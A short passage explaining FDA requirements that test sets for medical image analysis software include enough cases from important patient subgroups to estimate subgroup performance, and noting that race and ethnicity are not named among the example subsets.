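The FDA's regulations go further for several kinds of software that analyse medical images. The test set must contain a "sufficient" number of cases from important subsets of patients to estimate the device's performance in each subset, with confidence intervals. Subgroup sample size is therefore a legal requirement, although "sufficient" is not defined. The regulations give examples of subsets based on other illnesses, factors that could distort the results and how the images were taken. They don't mention race or ethnicity, so whether a small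 ethnic group counts as an important subset depends on the device and the FDA's review.
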